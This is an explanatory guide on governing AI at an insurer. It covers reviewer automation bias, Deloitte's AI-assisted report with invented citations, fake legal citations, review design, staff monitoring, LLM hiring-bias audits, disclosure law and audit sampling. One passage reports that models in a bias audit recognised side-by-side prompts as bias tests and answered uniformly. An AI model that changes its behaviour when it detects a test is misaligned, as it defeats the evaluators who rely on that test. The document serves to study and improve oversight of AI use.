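Reviewers do much worse once they trust the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

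A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. That rate would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the AI was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found automation bias rates below 10% in both groups.

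The tumour experts had committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. The insurer can easily do the same by having the handler record her decision and reason before the draft appears.

Time pressure didn't make the tumour experts follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had too little data left for a formal statistical test, so this is only suggestive.

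Expertise helps, but how much is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their own kind of work showed weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for claims handlers, although the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. A link to the right page of Mr Hale's policy would therefore probably help more than a paragraph explaining the draft.

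Many people suspect that fluent wording makes errors harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The insurer could run a small test by putting the same wrong clause into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

Reviewers' expectations also affect how carefully they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the results may not apply to people. Errors were present in 30% of the drafts. When the researchers told reviewers the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers said the rate was 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Whenever reviewers opened a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. Skipping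 the checks saved 21 minutes a draft but lost an average of 135 minutes a draft later, at 600 minutes for each error that reached the client.

This problem will get worse as the drafts improve. If only one letter in 200 has a serious error, a handler who sends forty a day will see about one a week, and she will find it hard to keep checking for them.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

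In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Three days before the final report, dated 4 July 2025, a department official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems. Nine were broken footnote links and three were about page numbers. Somebody had evidently checked the footnotes with some care, but the report also cited books that didn't exist, and those citations had no links to test.

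Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed fabricated material attributed to his colleagues. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also asked about a missing article by Carolyn Adams and one by Terry Carney with the wrong title. Deloitte told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about a quotation from a judge in a case about a welfare debt. Deloitte's report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders for the quotation, but the orders have no such paragraphs.

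Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance later released. Its team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. The employment department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. It demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the price, and Deloitte paid.

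Deloitte gave two accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said that the team had been trained to review output against source materials, and that the team's review had corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if somebody read the output without following the firm's process. Deloitte did not say in either account which sources the reviewer opened.

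The corrections also had problems. The report had cited one of the invented books in six footnotes, with different page numbers, and Deloitte proposed to replace all six with the same real chapter. Readers can find that chapter, but the replacement doesn't show that it supports six different sentences. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then checked more than 140 footnotes itself. Its list, which it also released, marks one article as accurate in footnote 81 and as needing review in footnote 73, although the two citations are identical.

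Different errors in the report needed different checks.

| Error | Check that finds it | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link | Click it | Yes |
| Invented book | Search a library catalogue | Mostly |
| Invented quotation | Open the judgment and search for the words | Yes, if it has the text |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Read the source | Only partly |

Deloitte said the errors didn't affect its findings. The department published a corrected report in October. The department replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

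The government also changed its contracts, although it didn't name Deloitte as the reason. Under new templates from the Department of Finance, agencies decide whether a consultant may use AI. Consultants who are allowed to use it must use only approved systems, check the quality of the output and keep detailed records. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel User Guide* (2025) warns agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. Oberon Review reported that a separate government plan promised to add clauses to the pre-drafted contract terms available to agencies. These clauses would make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. In December 2025, officials were still reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI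 Misuse* (2025).

The new templates are an improvement, mainly because of the records. But "quality checks" is as vague as "a human reviews it" unless the agency specifies the checks.

A similar case followed less than a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes a A$166,000 study for Western Australia on merging three universities. The study contained invented references and gave the sum of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. The wrong total may not have come from AI, since people make such mistakes too, but a spreadsheet formula would have caught it.

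### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers have often made the same mistake. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor.

*AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reported that the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, or about three new cases a day. Since then, the average has been about five a day. Better detection could explain some of the growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But hardly anyone rereads old filings, so earlier cases may have gone unnoticed. The list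 can't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody counts the filings whose citations are all real.

An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to find, since anyone with a legal database can look it up in a minute. The judge and the other side's lawyers also have a motive to check court filings. Mr Hale had nobody else checking for his error, and he took eight months to find it.

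### How many bad letters get through

Suppose the claims department sends 1,000 refusal letters a month and 5% of the drafts, or 50, have a serious error. A reviewer who catches 60% of them stops 30 and lets 20 through. How much a second reviewer helps depends on how many of those 20 she also misses.

| Review | Errors caught | Bad letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 20 |
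| Two, fully independent | 42 | 8 |
| Two, where the second catches 30% of what the first missed | 36 | 14 |
| Two who miss the same errors | 30 | 20 |

A second, independent reviewer also catches 60% of the 20 errors that reach her, which leaves eight. But if both reviewers see the same passage from the wrong policy edition, the second will approve clause 14 just as the first did. She may also read less carefully once she sees a colleague's initials. The insurer can make the reviews more independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict and having the second start from the policy instead of the draft.

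At four minutes a letter, a second review takes about 67 hours a month. If the reviewers are independent, that is roughly five and a half hours for each extra error caught. If they miss the same errors, the second review catches nothing more. The 60% catch rate is an assumption. The medical notes suggest that reviewers can do better, but the radiologists did much worse, so the insurer should measure its own rate.

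### Choosing the kind of check

| Method | What it misses | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | Omissions, and errors she is too tired or trusting to see | Output that could seriously harm someone or is hard to undo |
| A person reviews a sample | Nearly every individual error | Low-harm output that is easy to correct, such as internal summaries |
| Risk triggers a review | Errors in cases that nobody thought risky | Large volumes in which the dangerous cases are easy to recognise |
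| Software checks facts against sources | Unfair reasoning, and real sources that don't support the claim | Amounts, dates, clause numbers, quotations and citations |
| A second model checks the draft | Errors that both models make, or that come from a shared source | A first screen for contradictions in meaning |

Sampling shows how often errors occur but prevents very few of them. If a reviewer reads 50 of the 1,000 letters, she will see two or three bad ones and catch one or two, while about 48 other bad letters go out.

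Reviewers can use the same hours better if a risk trigger picks out the letters that need more time. The insurer could spend twelve minutes on each of the 200 riskiest letters and two minutes on each of the rest, for the same total time as four minutes on every letter. If the risky group had 30 of the 50 errors, and reviewers caught 85% of those and 40% of the others, 16 or 17 bad letters would go out instead of 20. But the trigger has to pick out the right letters, and before December nobody would have thought to put three-year policies in the risky group.

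Automatic checks are the best value for a letter because they are cheap and consistent. Software can look up Mr Hale's policy number, find his edition and confirm that it contains the clause in the draft. This check would have stopped his letter. Suppose half of the 50 errors are of this kind and the software catches 80% of them. That removes 20 and leaves 30 for the handler. If she still catches 60%, 12 bad letters go out. But the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and a green tick may make her less careful. If she caught only 40%, 18 would go out, only two fewer than without the software.

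A second model can compare meanings as well as numbers, so it might detect that a letter gives age as the reason when the handler's reason was wear. It should come from a different developer. It should also get the customer's policy directly from the claims system, because a second model that reads the same wrong edition will miss the first model's error. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* were reliable once they opened the right line, so the insurer should make the checking model quote a source passage for every factual sentence. The insurer shouldn't tell the model that the drafts are usually fine.

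For refusal letters, the insurer should run the automatic checks on every draft and have the handler review each one. It can add the second model if a trial shows that the model catches errors the handlers miss. For summaries of internal meetings, reading a few each month is enough.

### Signs that nobody is reading

An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign until the insurer knows how good the drafts are. If 5% of drafts have serious errors and a handler catches 60% of those, she should reject or correct about 30 of every 1,000 drafts for serious errors alone. A handler who changes only two in 1,000 either has unusually good drafts or isn't checking them. The insurer could plant a few faulty letters to help find out which, although *Counting the Bandages* cites research suggesting that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are.

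Review times are easier to interpret. A typical letter has about 375 words and takes about 90 seconds to read once. A handler who approves it after 15 seconds therefore hasn't read the whole letter, and one who approves it after 90 seconds hasn't had time to open the policy as well. Long times are less informative, because the handler may have left the draft on her screen during lunch.

Neither the rejection rate nor the review time should become a target. Handlers who must reject 3% of drafts will reject some over trivial points such as commas, and those who must spend four minutes on each letter will leave it open while they do something else. If most of the department approves letters in twenty seconds, the head of claims should look at the output target before she speaks to any of the handlers.

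## Treating staff, customers and others fairly

The assistant records when a claims handler opens a draft letter and when she sends it, so the head of claims can tell that she approved one in 15 seconds. The insurer also keeps everything she types for 30 days, including any request to explain an insurance term she should already know or to help her ask for time off for hospital treatment.

### What managers may do with the logs

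Without this log, the insurer's IT department can't find out whose prompt contained a medical report, and nobody can trace a wrong clause. Review times also protect customers like Mr Hale, who can't know whether anyone read his letter before sending it.

Employees can reply that a log kept for finding faults can easily be used to judge them too. A handler who asks many questions may look incompetent when she is only being careful. If handlers think their managers read their prompts, some will ask their questions on their own phones, where the insurer has no log and no contract with the AI provider.

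European law lets employers monitor staff, within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had dismissed an engineer after reading private messages in his work account. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts hadn't properly protected his private life, partly because they never established whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring. It also asked how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Asking handlers to consent wouldn't solve the problem, because few employees feel free to refuse.

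Some monitoring is illegal whatever the notice says. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives emotion recognition at work as an example of a use the AI Act prohibits. So the insurer can't turn on a feature in its phone software that rates how irritated a handler sounds.

In Germany, works councils, elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used private accounts that the employer couldn't see into, so the council had no say on that ground. Private accounts are the worst choice for customers' data, but if a firm like the insurer used an approved account with logs instead, its works council would almost certainly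 have a say.

A long-standing clause in the Teamsters union's contract with UPS, the American delivery company, lets UPS track its drivers by GPS but bars it from dismissing a driver solely on that information unless the driver was dishonest. The employer keeps the data it needs to run the business but generally has to find other evidence before dismissing anyone. The idea transfers well to works-council agreements on monitoring employees' AI prompts.

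The insurer could agree these rules with its own staff representatives.

| Purpose | What managers may see or do |
|---|---|
| Answering a complaint or finding a fault | Read the record of the letter concerned |
| Security | Read a full prompt only if an alert points to a leak |
| Planning work | See totals for teams of ten or more |
| Concern about one handler's checking | See her review times and edits for a set period, after telling her |
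| Appraisal, pay and dismissal | Never rely on the log alone, except for dishonesty |

The fourth rule has a drawback, because a handler who knows someone is watching may check properly for a month and then stop. But the insurer can still see her team's average, and it has no reason to read questions from handlers who check well.

### What audits of language models found

Software used in decisions about people may treat two similar people differently. Researchers usually test for this with pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

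Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applications each, written for real American job adverts. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to giving each a telephone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total, slightly more than the 1.6 percentage points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large American companies.

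The newer models, by contrast, either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. That fits OpenAI's models, though the audit can't show what caused the change.

Another 2026 audit seems to contradict this one. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to act as either a recruiter or a senior HR expert and estimate a salary. In both roles, every model's average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. On a salary of $50,000, that is $490 to $1,410 a year.

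However, the versions also differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight tests, while male-sounding wording raised it in all eight. So part of the gap comes from the adjectives. That still matters to applicants, because referees often describe women and men in these different terms. Most of the models were also old, including GPT-3.5.

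Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five much newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the data don't show for certain that position matters more. They warn that their results don't prove that any product is fair, because they could have missed smaller effects, or effects of dialect or photographs.

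The crude bias of 2023 seems to have faded in newer models, but a firm can't infer from any of these audits how its own tool behaves. A model that is neutral about interviews may not be neutral about pay. Adding "treat everyone fairly" to the prompt isn't a reliable fix either. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that simple instructions of this kind failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer, producing gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

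### A test the insurer can run

The insurer's committee still has to decide about the tool that ranks claims by suspected fraud. The insurer can make two copies of each of a set of old claims, changing only the claimant's name, and count how often the tool flags just one of the two.

The insurer should send the two versions of a test claim separately. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under several names side by side, the models ranked them equal every time and usually recognised the request as a test of bias. The models also ranked applications equal when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models are biased by race. If the tool ranks claims in batches, the insurer should mix the test claims with ordinary ones and vary their order.

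Both groups must contain the same claims. Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find a large racial gap (0.32 points on a five-point scale) in one of their side tests. The gap almost vanished when they compared the same applications, because the two groups had seen different ones. The insurer should also plant a known bias, for example by adding a few points to one group's scores, and check that its analysis detects it.

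A small test can easily miss a real gap. If the tool treats 5.8% of pairs differently, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, a test of 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points either way, which is as large as the gap that model showed. With 5,000 pairs, the margin falls to about 0.7 points. The larger test would take 10,000 requests and cost $850 at 8.5 cents each, the price of a long prompt to Fable 5. That is a small expense for a tool that accuses people of fraud.

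Changing names won't reveal every kind of unfairness, because the tool might flag claims as suspicious when they come from poor districts or are clumsily written by people using a second language. The insurer should also compare real results, such as refusals, waiting times and successful complaints, by customers' age and district. Checking ethnicity or disability would require sensitive data. According to Orrick, the July amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for some processing that detects bias, so the legal department should check whether the insurer's test qualifies.

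*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that job adverts in assertive language lowered the scores they gave female candidates. The effect was moderate, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no correlation). It came mainly from prompts that stated the candidate's group, which a CV may not do. The personnel department can still rewrite an advert in plainer terms and compare the scores.

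The insurer should use AI to draft job adverts but not to score or reject applicants. It probably fills too few posts each year for scoring to save much time, and the AI Act lists AI for recruitment as high-risk, along with AI that evaluates employees' performance. The insurer can use the fraud ranking if the tests go well and a handler can give her own reason for every investigation. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and in 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that even a score can count as such a decision if the firm that receives it relies on it heavily. The ranking could therefore still count as one if a handler simply follows it.

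### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

The best-known lawsuit about AI screening tools is still undecided. HR Dive reports that Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. In 2024, the judge accepted that a vendor could count as an employer's agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for provisional approval as a low bar.

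In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

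The applicants want the court to let them sue as a class on behalf of potentially millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that each employer decides which features to turn on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

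Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most job applications end that way and people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. But the data the applicants obtained doesn't include ages, which is a problem for them too. An employer could face the same gap if somebody challenged its hiring. The insurer should therefore record which AI features its personnel software has and when anyone turned them on.

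### Telling people that AI helped

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and that the postponement of the high-risk duties didn't affect most of them. A chatbot must tell people that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. An agent that writes to customers must also disclose whom it acts for. These duties fall on the provider, which includes a firm that builds its own chatbot. A line in the terms and conditions or a general notice that a website uses AI isn't enough.

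Mr Hale's letter doesn't need such a notice. In its guidelines, the European Commission exempts AI drafts that a person has "properly reviewed" and sent as the customer's main contact. It adds that firms shouldn't avoid the duty merely because a person could have intervened. A handler who approves letters in 15 seconds therefore weakens the insurer's legal position and makes its letters worse. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

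A firm must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as a listed company's report to investors. It needn't do so if someone has reviewed the substance and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility. Checking the spelling doesn't count as a review, and the exception lapses if AI rewrites the text after the review. Ordinary advertising, internal documents and private business letters don't need a label, though an advert that makes health or sustainability claims may. According to AKOS, providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in a form that software can detect. The marketing team shouldn't remove these marks or the content credentials.

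Where the law doesn't require firms to disclose their use of AI, they have a reason not to. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communication and analysis to art. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference, and people who liked technology lost less trust but still lost some.

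In the same research, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, which is a reason to disclose it. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 4 points on a 100-point scale and exposure lowers it by 10. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless more than 40% of customers find out. Few would find out individually, which favours silence for a firm that cares only about trust, but a single newspaper story could expose every letter at once.

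It also isn't clear that the insurer should want to keep all the trust it loses. A customer who knows that software drafted a refusal may check the clause against his policy, and Mr Hale's letter would have benefited from such a check. University of Arizona researchers acknowledge that the trust penalty may fade as AI becomes more common. People in an experiment also have no claim at stake, whereas a real customer may care more about the decision than about how the letter was drafted.

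The insurer could handle its different readers as follows.

| Reader | What the insurer tells them |
|---|---|
| A customer who gets a refusal | A named person decided the claim and checked the letter; AI helped to draft it |
| A customer using a chatbot or dealing with an agent | This is an AI system acting for the insurer, and here is how to reach a person |
| A business client paying for a report | Which parts AI will help with, before the work starts |
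| A colleague | AI wrote this and nobody has checked it yet, if that is true |

Business clients need to know about AI use early because they may have agreed a price or promised someone else confidentiality. Deloitte's client in Australia learned of some of the AI use only after the errors came out. Colleagues need to be told much less. An employee doesn't have to announce that AI corrected her grammar, but she should say so if she forwards an unchecked AI summary, because the reader may otherwise base a decision on it.

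The sentence in the refusal letter should begin with the person who decided, or some customers will think a machine turned them down. The insurer could test how the sentence affects trust by including it in half its refusal letters for two months and comparing complaints between the two groups.

### Pressure, skill and credit

AI can disadvantage staff even when nobody monitors or scores them. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven discussion groups held with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. The workers described pressure to adopt the tools without clear guidance. They said that old advice no longer helped, and that employers kept performance targets the same or raised them while staff did the extra checking.

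One policy analyst had left her job because fraudsters were using AI to forge identity documents so quickly and so well that she couldn't keep up without rejecting genuine ones. The study is small, three years old and about people who know technology well, and it was mainly about how human the tools seem. Still, a claims handler who gets AI-made repair invoices has much the same problem. Her output target should allow for the time she spends on doubtful documents, even if the AI assistant helps her write letters faster.

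The evidence on lost skill is limited but worrying. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Writing letters is also a different skill from finding growths, but a handler who never looks up a clause herself will find it harder to notice a wrong one, and new handlers may never learn how.

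The insurer could have each handler write five letters a month without the assistant, and have new staff work without it for their first three months. This takes some time, but it keeps the department able to work if the vendor withdraws the model.

The agreement that ended the 2023 strike by American screenwriters bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, and studios must tell a writer if material they give her came from AI. AI output doesn't count as literary material under the agreement, so it can't take a writer's credit away. Credit also matters in handlers' appraisals, which would be unfair if a manager credited the AI assistant with every quick letter and blamed the handler for every mistake.

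During the pilot, the insurer should let handlers decline to use the assistant without giving a reason. Afterwards, it can reasonably expect them to use the assistant, as it does with the claims system, but it shouldn't set targets for how often. Targets would reward handlers for generating drafts that they then throw away.

### Who can change a decision

Critics say ethics statements have little effect, and some evidence supports this. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas to answer. Reading a professional code of ethics first made no measurable difference to their answers. Dilemmas on paper differ from those at work, but the result suggests that the insurer shouldn't expect a statement of values on its website to have much effect.

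Ethics boards have a mixed record. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one member. The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, achieved more. In the same year, it advised against face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, it voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Axon announced such drones for schools anyway, nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. Outsiders had also criticised the plan, so the resignations may not have been decisive. But the members could embarrass the company only because the board and its advice were public.

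Staff can also change decisions on their own. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. Those employees had skills that rivals wanted, and their protest interested newspapers. Claims handlers have less bargaining power, which is a reason to give them a formal role in decisions.

A separate ethics board seems excessive for a firm of 2,000, since it would meet rarely and know little about claims. The insurer already has a committee that reviews high-tier uses, and it could add an elected staff representative and someone from a consumer advice service. Either should be able to delay a use for a month and require a written answer. They shouldn't have a permanent veto, because the head of claims is accountable for the result.

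Customers also need a way to object. If the insurer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for putting Mr Hale's details into the assistant, the GDPR lets him object, and the insurer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would struggle to find any, since a handler can write the letter herself. If 1% of customers objected, a department sending 1,200 letters a day would write about 12 without the assistant.

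Some problems will not be reported through these routes because the person who notices them is afraid of their manager. EU law requires firms with at least 50 workers to have a confidential channel for reporting certain breaches of EU law, and protects people who use it from retaliation. The firm must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

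A report about something unfair but legal might not qualify for legal whistleblower protection. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer notices that the fraud tool keeps flagging customers from one housing estate, and that her manager likes the savings. The insurer should promise her the same protection in its own whistleblowing policy and send her report to internal audit rather than to the head of claims, who is responsible for the tool.

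## Testing whether the rules work

When the handler's report about the housing estate reaches internal audit, the auditor will find that the insurer has a policy, a register, a table of data classes and a completed form for the fraud tool. But she can't tell from these documents whether staff follow the rules or whether the controls catch anything.

### How an auditor tests a rule

For each rule, the auditor can identify the control that enforces it, ask for evidence that the control operated, and then test the control with a case it should block.

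| Rule | Control | Evidence that it operated | Case to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical reports in unapproved tools | Upload filter on laptops | A year of blocked uploads, and a list of laptops running the filter | Upload an invented medical report to a public chatbot |
| The assistant reads only the handler's own claims | Live access check | Access decisions, including refusals | Ask for a colleague's claim |
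| A handler checks every refusal | Review screen | Review times and edits | Plant a draft with the wrong amount |
| Someone can stop an agent at any hour | Duty list and off switch | The record of the last drill | Ring the number on a Saturday night |

A rule can fail at any of these points. There may be no control to enforce it, or the filter may run on only 1,700 of 2,000 laptops. An empty log could mean that nobody tried to upload a medical report or that the filter was off. The test upload shows whether the filter is working that day.

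The auditor should ask for the whole log and choose entries from it herself, because a department asked for "some examples" will send ones that make it look good. She should also vary her tests, because a filter that blocks a PDF may let through a photograph of the same page, or a description of an injury that contains no medical terms. The head of security needs to know about the tests in advance, or someone may mistake an invented patient's data for a real breach and report it to the data protection authority.

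Handlers using the fraud tool must give their own reason for every investigation. If 31 of 40 investigations from the housing estate contain the same pasted sentence, the handlers are probably following the tool's ranking, even though every form is complete.

### What 149 clean letters show

The auditor also wants to know how often refusal letters contain serious errors. Suppose the insurer sent 12,000 in a year. The auditor decides in advance what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong amount or a clause that isn't in the customer's policy. She then checks 149 randomly chosen letters against their claim files and policies, and finds no serious errors.

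If 2% of all the letters had serious errors, the chance of drawing 149 without one would be 0.98^149, or about 4.9%. A clean sample therefore lets her conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 2% or more, she would get a clean sample at most one time in 20. With 148 letters, the chance would be 5.03%, so 149 is the smallest sample that works.

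The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every letter had the same chance of selection. If the list leaves out letters with missing records, it may leave out the worst ones. Reading all of one Tuesday's letters wouldn't do either, because that day's errors may share a cause.
- She notices every serious error. If she notices only 80% of them, a clean sample supports a rate below about 2.5%, not 2%.
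- She fixed the sample size beforehand. If she finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 3.1%, and she can't rescue the result by reading letters until the figure looks better. To allow for one error and still support a rate below 2%, she would have had to plan for 236 letters.
- The result describes that year's letters. A new model or index could change the rate the following week.

At 15 minutes a letter, checking the sample takes about 37 hours, which is manageable once a year. But 2% of 12,000 letters is 240, so the insurer could pass this audit and still have sent many bad ones.

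A random sample is also likely to miss a rare fault with a single cause. After Mr Hale complained, the insurer found 12 other refusals that relied on a clause missing from the customer's policy. If those were 12 of the year's 12,000 refusals, a random sample of 149 had only about a 14% chance of including any of them. All 12 were among 90 letters to customers with three-year policies, and a sample of 20 from those 90 would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one. The auditor should add small samples from unusual groups, such as old policy editions, rare products and letters in a second language, though she won't always guess the right group.

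### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines through which a firm directs its use of AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. The standard's main clauses cover the firm's situation, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. An annex adds 38 controls, one of which requires a firm to decide when to record event logs and to record them at least whenever the AI system is in use.

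A firm doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It must also hold internal audits at planned intervals to check that the system meets both the firm's own rules and the standard's, and is "effectively implemented and maintained". It must choose auditors who can be objective, so the head of claims couldn't audit the letter assistant herself.

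The standard came out in December 2023. The European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023) records that the European standards body CEN approved it without modification on 13 March 2026 and gave national bodies until September to adopt it. CEN's approval doesn't by itself mean that a firm following the standard complies with the AI Act.

Outside bodies can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) published additional rules for those bodies in July 2025 because auditors need specialised knowledge of AI. A certificate shows that one of these bodies examined the firm's management system within a stated scope and found that it met the standard. It doesn't show that the firm's letters are correct, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The firm chooses its own risk criteria, and its managers approve any remaining risk. In principle, an insurer could assess a 5% error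 rate, accept it and keep its certificate, provided it met its other obligations.

A certificate's scope is easy to overlook. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 covering four services, including Bedrock. A follow-up audit a year later had no findings. If the insurer runs its model on Bedrock, the certificate and audit are some evidence of how Amazon manages the service. But Anthropic trained the model and the insurer built the index, so the certificate wouldn't have prevented the trouble with clause 14. The insurer should ask any certified vendor for the scope and the statement of applicability, because the excluded controls may be the ones it cares about.

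### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, which doesn't certify firms against it. The framework has four functions: "Govern" (accountability and culture), "Map" (identifying risks in context), "Measure" (analysing them) and "Manage" (prioritising and responding to them). Each function is divided into more specific outcomes. One outcome under "Manage" is having a working way to switch off a system that behaves differently from its intended use, with people assigned to do it. The insurer's storm-claims agent, which nobody on duty could stop, would not have met this outcome.

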